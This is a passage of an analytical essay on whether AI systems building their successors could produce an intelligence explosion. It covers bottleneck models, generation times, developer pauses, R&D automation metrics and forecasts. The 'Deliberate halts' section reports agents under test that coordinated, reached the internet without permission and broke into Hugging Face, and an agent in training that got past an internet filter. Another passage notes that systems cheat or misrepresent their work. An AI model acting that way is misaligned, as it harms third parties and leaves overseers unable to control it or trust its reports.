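The Interconnects essay suggests that AI research's reliance on intuition and luck could hold the chain back. It describes the research as messy work in which people look through data, develop intuitions and start expensive training runs on little more than a feeling. One team found that a small set of artificial examples for teaching a model to follow instructions also made it better at mathematics. The essay calls this a lucky find that could not have been reached by steadily improving a score. It expects AI to be good at rapid trial and error on narrow measures, which makes a model somewhat better but does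 not produce ideas like the one that led someone to try training GPT-3.

This account of where the last human tasks might be is plausible, but it may not remain true. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI systems were better than human experts at predicting which ideas would work, at least in some situations. The essay also said companies were unlikely to give AI systems doing research free use of scarce compute. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to AI that writes code internally had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows that a shortage of chips had not kept AI out of the work, though not that the AI chose its own research directions.

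### When only part of the system improves

AI's own methods can have a bottleneck as well. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary algorithms, whose efficiencies are A₁ and A₂. Their costs add up, so overall efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If a computer spends 50 hours on each of two algorithms, and AI makes the second ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 hours to 55. A hundredfold improvement would reduce it to 50.5. Even if the second algorithm took no time at all, overall efficiency would only double, because the first would still take 50 hours. If the second had originally taken 90 of the 100 hours, eliminating that time would have raised efficiency tenfold.

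A chain that improved only one algorithm would therefore advance quickly at first, then stall until AI began to improve the other algorithm too. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as running a finished model faster, and least where they take many, such as designing a new type of network. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about the transformer, the second kind of work produced most of the gains in pretraining efficiency since 2012. AI that was superb at everything except finding another advance as large as the transformer might then run out of large improvements fairly soon.

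Something similar could happen with AI's abilities. In what Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow acceleration, the abilities that help AI find better algorithms would improve faster than the rest, as would, probably, its abilities in mathematics and programming in general.

Broad abilities will accelerate too only if gains in algorithms keep carrying over to them. Suppose the total feedback from better algorithms to further improvements has a strength of 1.2, where anything above 1 means acceleration, and each 1 percent gain in efficiency weakens the response of broad abilities to further gains by 0.3 percent. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the feedback for broad abilities is then 1.2 minus 0.3, or 0.9, which is too weak for acceleration. Progress in algorithms would accelerate, but progress in broad abilities would not.

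A dramatic rise on one measure can hide this difference. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before making a mistake. If its reliability rises to 100 percent, this time becomes infinite, but the system has only stopped making mistakes at the tasks being measured. METR's time horizon is somewhat similar. An infinite horizon would mean that a model could do tasks of the kind in METR's collection perfectly at any length. That model might still be unable to learn a new job from a few examples, and a later model might solve much harder problems.

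A narrow acceleration would still produce a chain of successors, each better at AI research than the last. But unless the gains extended to other abilities, the systems might never reach human level in all areas.

### The time between generations

Most models of the feedback use differential equations that treat AI as improving continuously, so that every small gain immediately helps to produce the next one. Ord argues that this leaves out an important quantity, the generation time, which is how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes. He compares the loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. In AI, a step can last months or years.

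Ord uses this to work out when growth could have a vertical asymptote, meaning that capability passes every finite level before some definite date. Two conditions must both hold:

1. The generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period.
2. The improvements, added together, grow without bound.

The second condition is easy to meet, since each generation could add the same fixed amount, or even a slowly shrinking one. The first is much harder, and no improvement within a generation can make up for missing it. If every generation takes at least a day, for example, only finitely many can happen in a century, and since each adds a finite amount, the total is finite.

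The number of generations depends heavily on how their length changes:

| Length of successive generations | Completed after 2 years | Completed after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Always 3 months | 8 | 20 |
| 12 months, 6, then always 3 | 4 | 16 |
| 12 months, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on (12/n) | 3 | 82 |
| 12 months, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on (halving) | No limit | No limit |

Only the last row, which is the pattern in Solomonoff's speed explosion, allows a vertical asymptote. In the third row, generation times shrink towards zero but there is no asymptote, because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no upper bound. That row's 82 generations in five years would still be an extraordinary pace.

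Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time between generations can get arbitrarily close to zero. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more. If every generation took three months and doubled capability, AI would improve sixteenfold in a year and about a thousandfold in two and a half years. If the gain itself doubled each time, from twofold to fourfold, eightfold and sixteenfold, AI would improve 1,024-fold in the first year. That is faster than exponential growth, but capability would still be finite at every date.

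Developers may be able to shorten the loop. They can improve an existing model repeatedly after pretraining instead of starting again, and more efficient methods let them reach a given capability with a shorter training run. But if they use an efficiency gain to shorten training, they can't also use it to make the next model more capable. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far these approaches can go.

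Some improvement loops already take only seconds. An AI agent can rewrite the software that surrounds it, and the new version can rewrite it again. Ord expects such loops to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. By contrast, he estimates that designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. A chain would probably use loops of many lengths, and the slow ones would hold it back once the fast ones ran out of improvements.

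He therefore considers it plausible that an explosion would go through three phases. Progress would speed up while AI replaced slow human work and generation times fell. Once generation times could fall no further, progress would continue at a high but steady percentage rate, and finally it would level off. The ceiling might be far below the limits of intelligence itself, because neural networks, silicon chips or the available data could set a lower one. A chain that started from a poor design might stall even earlier.

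The time it takes to build each generation of AI rules out, or at least makes unlikely, an intelligence explosion in which growth becomes infinite. This is a much weaker objection to a long and rapid chain, which needs only a modest number of generations.

### Deliberate halts

Chalmers's list of defeaters includes "active prevention", and in 2026 two leading developers held back some of their own work. In July, some of the roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability coordinated, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*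 (2026) reported that the company had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks.

A broader pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an OpenAI agent in training had got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. Reuters later reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and it had apparently not resumed by early October 2026.

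These pauses show that developers can stop parts of the process when they have a strong enough reason. But each company paused only its own work, and a competitor could continue the chain. The August pauses were also short. To stop the chain, a halt would have to cover every developer able to continue it and last indefinitely.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period, and prepare tools to check whether companies and other countries keep to an agreement. They also propose ways to pause particular research work in data centres. Local opposition already affects the supply of compute. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in The Economist cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

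Even if people halted the chain, they would still be able to build smarter systems, so they could restart it whenever they changed their minds.

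## How much AI now contributes to building its successors

Models of the feedback mostly describe a future in which AI does all the research. By late 2026, AI was already doing a large part of the research at the leading developers. It is hard to tell how much this speeds up progress, because the companies hold most of the data and AI can do a lot of work without bringing the next system much closer.

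### What the developers measure

The simplest measure is the share of code that AI writes. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. Google says only that its staff use AI, to different degrees, in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or coming up with research ideas.

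Besides writing code, researchers decide which experiments to run, wait for them to finish and work out what the results mean. AI may write code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, such as a program that draws a single chart, and this raises AI's share of the code without replacing any human work.

Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much finished code per day to the company's shared programs in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much more research this represents. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, and on that assumption every economic model he considered implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output.

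Eight times the code need not mean eight times the research. Suppose research output is proportional to c^α, where c is the amount of code and the researcher's other work stays the same. Eight times the code then gives 8^½ ≈ 2.8 times the research if α is ½, but only twice as much if α is ⅓. If half of the code is padding, the useful amount has only quadrupled, and research output grows by a factor of 2 or 1.6, respectively. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

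Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring research itself. Its main figure is the share of AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning Claude does the work and people supervise only at a high level. This share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. The newsletter writer therandomarchivist says in *2027* that AI at least collaborated with the researchers in more than 90 percent of the measured tasks. About 30,000 agents were running at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August.

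Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the index would be too high if the models overestimate their own part. Even an accurate index would not directly measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude took over 26 percent of the researchers' work completely and the rest took as long as before, the same staff would get about 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as much done. Any larger gain would have to come from AI helping people with the other 74 percent.

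In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. By August, its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 workdays for every day a human worked. This figure measures how long the agents ran, whether or not their results were usable. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

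Developers also ask their staff how much AI helps. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) judged one such survey weak evidence because it covered too few people and its questions were too coarse and poorly framed. People also find it hard to judge their own productivity. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people may not have become better at estimating their effect.

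### Whole research projects

Chan and colleagues report that the best AI systems can now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, whereas in 2023 they could do only tasks that take experts seconds. In one case, AI systems working on their own found better solutions to an AI safety problem than human experts had. In another, a system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference, though workshops usually accept less finished work than the main conference.

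AI-run research has done worse with stricter judges. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with another model on one of the papers had much the same outcome. Two cases are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but they suggest that an AI can carry out every technical step of a project without producing anything that experts in the field would accept.

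In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 also cannot solve some debugging problems from the company's research that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Chan and colleagues write that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat or misrepresent what they have done. If researchers have to check everything an agent reports, they lose some of the time it saves them.

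Choosing good experiments may be the hardest part to hand over to AI. According to therandomarchivist, TasteVal, a benchmark of this kind of judgement, shows two rates of progress. Performance has recently doubled about every three months on the measure based on experimental compute, but it doubles every 14.6 months on the stricter measure, the quality of the final result for a fixed budget. Over a year, the faster rate gives about a 16-fold improvement and the slower one less than a twofold improvement.

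### Small closed loops

Some experiments let AI improve a piece of software over many rounds without human help. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, works as follows:

1. A person supplies a program and an automatic way to score it.
2. A language model proposes changes to the program.
3. A computer runs each new version and scores it.
4. The best versions go into a database, and the model sees some of them when it proposes the next changes.

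Google used AlphaEvolve, which relies on Gemini to propose code changes, to speed up part of the code that trains Gemini models. Gemini therefore helped to build its own successor. That part of the code became 23 percent faster, but total training time fell by only 1 percent. This implies that it had accounted for about a twentieth of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5 percent. To keep speeding up training, AlphaEvolve would have to improve other parts of the process, including some where changes are harder to score.

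The Darwin Gödel Machine, built by the AI researcher Jeff Clune and a team from the Japanese company Sakana AI, is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. A coding agent is a language model together with a program that gives it tools and instructions. The system is named after the Gödel machine, an older idea for a system that would change its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead of requiring a proof.

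Today Headline's *AI that can modify and improve its own code is here* describes how an agent does this. The agent takes a programming test, reads the records of its own attempts, then proposes and makes one change to its code. The new version takes the test. Every version that works goes into an archive, even if it scores lower than the version it came from, and the agent can choose any archived version as the starting point for another change. Keeping a slightly worse version helps the search avoid dead ends, because it may lead to a much better one later.

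After 80 generations, the agent's score had risen from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, another programming test. This is a real chain of successors, and the agent uses the programming skill that improved to improve itself. But the language model inside it never changed, and Ord expects loops of that kind to run out of improvements quickly.

In other experiments, AI trains a model or improves how one is trained. In one evaluation, described by therandomarchivist, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models had to rewrite a small language model's training process to make it faster. GPT-6.2 Astra cut the training time by an average of 42.87 percent, and GPT-6.2 Sol cut it by 14.59 percent. The experiments were short and used one type of chip, so they do not show whether the same changes would help a frontier model.

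In RSI Arena, published in October 2026, ten AI agents each received a language model that had only been pretrained and a budget for experiments. Their task was to turn the model into a useful assistant, and all ten succeeded. GPT-6 Astra did best, closing a median of 76 percent of the gap between the starting model and a reference assistant. However, people have already published many methods for this task, and none of the agents produced a better version of itself.

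These loops all have a quick automatic score, which AI research as a whole lacks. They are good evidence that AI can improve parts of an AI system without help, but weak evidence about what would happen if it had to improve the whole system repeatedly.

### Whether progress has sped up

If AI's help matters much, the companies that use it most should be progressing faster than before. Anthropic checks this with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, comparing how quickly its models' scores rise now with how quickly they rose in the past. The estimates have varied widely:

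| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 1.86 to 4.28 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | At least 1.5 times |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's analysis, including unreleased models, November 2026 | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |

The spring figures show how unreliable such estimates can be. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, by the forecaster forecastingaifutures, uses Anthropic's graph to estimate that scores rose by about 8 points in the two months before Mythos Preview. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months, which suggests a threefold speed-up. Anthropic's highest estimate would make it 8.6 months' worth of progress. There are so few scores after the supposed change of pace that a single model can have a large effect if it happens to be unusually good or to come out early.

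Todd argued in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain the jump. He cited an internal survey of 18 Anthropic researchers, only one of whom thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist. In September 2026, Anthropic still saw no sustained doubling of its pace.

The best evidence is a report METR published on 5 November about its roughly eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. The AI commentator thezvi quotes it at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on algorithmic efficiency and training compute, and internal documents about work that AI had done on its own. METR concluded that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as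 fast since October 2025 as before, so the company had made about two years' progress in one. Its overall judgement was more cautious. It thought the pace of progress had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Unreleased models explain part of the difference from earlier estimates. Someone looking only at released models could see steady progress with one jump at Mythos. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three further models finished training, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. Successive models can therefore finish about a month or two apart even if each takes longer to train, because training runs can overlap. But a run that starts before the previous one ends cannot benefit fully from the earlier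 model's abilities.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI use accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. On that estimate, AI adds about 0.7 times the old pace, and other causes add about 0.2 times. METR stressed that the 80 percent figure is very uncertain, and thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

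The measured acceleration could be misleading for several reasons. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and training improves performance most on such tasks. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look fast. Outsiders cannot check much of the analysis, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to verify. He said the removed details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but thought it hard to say exactly how much.

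Still, METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report with other internal data, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

Anthropic's staff thought AI helped them far more than the company's overall pace suggests. In informal polls in October, users of the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about twelve times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence. In the growth formula, twelve times the research labour would make progress 4.4 times as fast if λ, which measures how much extra researchers help, is 0.6, and 2.4 times as fast if λ is 0.35. Both are above METR's 1.9. The employees may have overestimated their gains, or they may now finish some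 tasks very quickly but still wait for experiments and for one another. The comparison is also slightly unfair to them, because the 1.9 is an average over a year and the best model was available only at the end of it.

A self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue with human labour and compute held fixed, so a doubled pace does not yet qualify as one. Anthropic's compute was still growing, even if its growth had not sped up, and people remained in charge of the research. Staff told METR that AI mainly assisted them and made few fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that these would soon matter more. If AI help stopped improving, the pace might stay at its new level without rising further.

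### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how close the feedback is to sustaining itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and needed three numbers:

1. The returns to research effort, r. They used 1, so that doubling research effort doubles algorithmic efficiency.
2. The response of capability to efficiency. They used 6.5 index points for every increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of efficiency. Doubling efficiency increases this logarithm by 0.69, so it adds about 4.5 points.
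3. The response of research productivity to capability, which is the percentage by which one more index point increases the research that gets done.

The loop sustains itself if a doubling of efficiency leads to more than a doubling of research productivity, because the next doubling of efficiency then comes sooner. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, so productivity has to double within 4.5 points. This works out at about 15 percent per point, since 1/6.5 = 0.154. (The percentages here compound continuously, like interest that a bank adds at every moment.)

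The estimate of the actual response relies on reports of how much AI had helped engineers. Since coding agents came out, the index had risen by about 16 points and the engineers' productivity had increased about fourfold. That is about 9 percent per point (ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087), so productivity doubles every 8 points. At this rate, a doubling of efficiency raises research productivity by only about 48 percent, too little to keep up with the growing difficulty of the research.

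On these numbers, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs. This result changes if r is different or the productivity gain is larger. The next table shows the result for a range of r values consistent with published estimates of efficiency growth. Its last column uses the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, which would be about 16 percent per point over 16 points.

| r | Gain needed per index point | Is a fourfold gain (9% per point) enough? | Is a twelvefold gain (16% per point) enough? |
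|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 38% | No | No |
| 1 | 15% | No | Just |
| 1.4 | 11% | No | Yes |
| 2.1 | 7% | Yes | Yes |

The last column does not establish that Anthropic has passed the threshold. The staff's estimates are unreliable, and they describe models that came out after the index had risen further. If it had risen by 24 points instead of 16, a twelvefold gain would be only about 10 percent per point. Even if engineers are four or twelve times as fast at their own tasks, the whole organisation may gain much less, as METR's measurements suggest.

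The 6.5 is uncertain for a different reason. Calculating it requires assuming that an index point corresponds to the same efficiency gain everywhere on the scale and at every level of compute. If methods such as the transformer get much of their advantage from scale, efficiency gains on a fixed stock of chips could add fewer points than past gains did, and the threshold would then be higher than 15 percent.

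The productivity gain per point seems to be rising. The 9 percent is an average since coding agents came out, so it doesn't show any recent change. Suppose the first 8 points made engineers 1.5 times as productive and the next 8 made them 2.67 times as productive again. The total gain would still be fourfold, but the response would have risen from 5 to 12 percent per point. Whether the loop sustains itself now depends on the current value. Cunningham and colleagues think there is ample evidence of such an increase, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues likewise judge that the gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it.

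Companies could settle much of this with data they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how quickly algorithmic efficiency grows inside the company, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The last figure would be much more useful than the share of code AI writes, because one good idea can matter more than a large amount of code.

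### Forecasts of an AI that builds its successor alone

In autumn 2026, company leaders began to say the feedback loop was already under way. According to therandomarchivist, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was starting to get onto the "RSI treadmill" (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), with researchers and models working together on the next models. Two weeks later, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was already helping the company train and release models faster, and that he expected this to speed up further over the next twelve months.

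These statements are less dramatic than they may sound, because people use the term in different ways. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover almost every technology in history, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Brin described people and AI working together, so his remark fits only the broader meaning. Even if AI becomes able to do all the research, companies might keep people involved because of regulation or because they are slow to change how they operate.

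OpenAI assesses its models against risk levels that it defines in advance. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates the model Astra "High" for AI self-improvement and places the other model, Sol, below that level. Astra was the first model with this rating that OpenAI released to outside users. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports the same rating for the version OpenAI added to ChatGPT the following week.

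In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, "High" meant that a model helped as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. An AI that could carry out all AI research by itself would be rated "Critical", the next category. The rating is therefore consistent with METR's finding at Anthropic that AI makes people much faster but does not replace them. According to McCandlish's summary, METR thinks AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

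Clark expects that to change soon. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that he gave about a 30 percent chance that by 2027 an AI would build its successor with no human involvement, and roughly 60 percent by the end of 2028. In October he moved the year he considered most likely from 2028 to 2027. He had worried that AI might become excellent at coding without learning which experiments are worth running, and the TasteVal results reduced this worry. But the results are reassuring mainly on the faster of TasteVal's two measures. If the slower one, with a doubling time of 14.6 months, is the better guide, AI's judgement could hold the process back for longer than he expects.

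The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published an update on 10 November, largely in response to METR's investigation. All six of its researchers thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress by much. They mean an AI that can fully automate coding and has research judgement as good as the best human's. One of their extrapolations gave a 65 percent chance of this by the end of 2027. Anthropic has called it plausible that AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

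Forecasts for this kind of work have recently been too slow. In 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* suggested that, if trends continued, AI agents might in under a decade match human researchers on challenging projects that take months. By 2026, Chan and colleagues were citing tentative extrapolations that such projects would be automated in mid-2028. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. The forecasters who now name 2027 had reason to revise their dates, but they may be giving too much weight to one company's results over one year.

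METR saw no evidence that progress at Anthropic would stop within the next twelve months for lack of compute, data or further improvements to algorithms. It said it was not confident in this conclusion and that its view of these bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic removed most of the supporting analysis.

The R&D Automation Index shows how much a forecast can depend on the shape of the curve. In a post that thezvi quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolates Anthropic's figures and concludes that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. One can check how sensitive this is with just the first and last values, taking them as 1 and 26 percent:

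| Date | If the share grows by 25 points every six months | If the odds grow by the same factor every six months |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 1% | 1% |
| August 2026 | 26% | 26% |
| February 2027 | 51% | 92% |
| August 2027 | 76% | Over 99% |

The odds, meaning the share that Claude leads divided by the share that it does not, rose about 35-fold in the first six months. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve of this kind, but a straight line fits two points equally well. Both extrapolations assume that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work Claude has already taken on. If researchers delegated the best-defined tasks first, the share could rise quickly and then slow well short of 100 percent.
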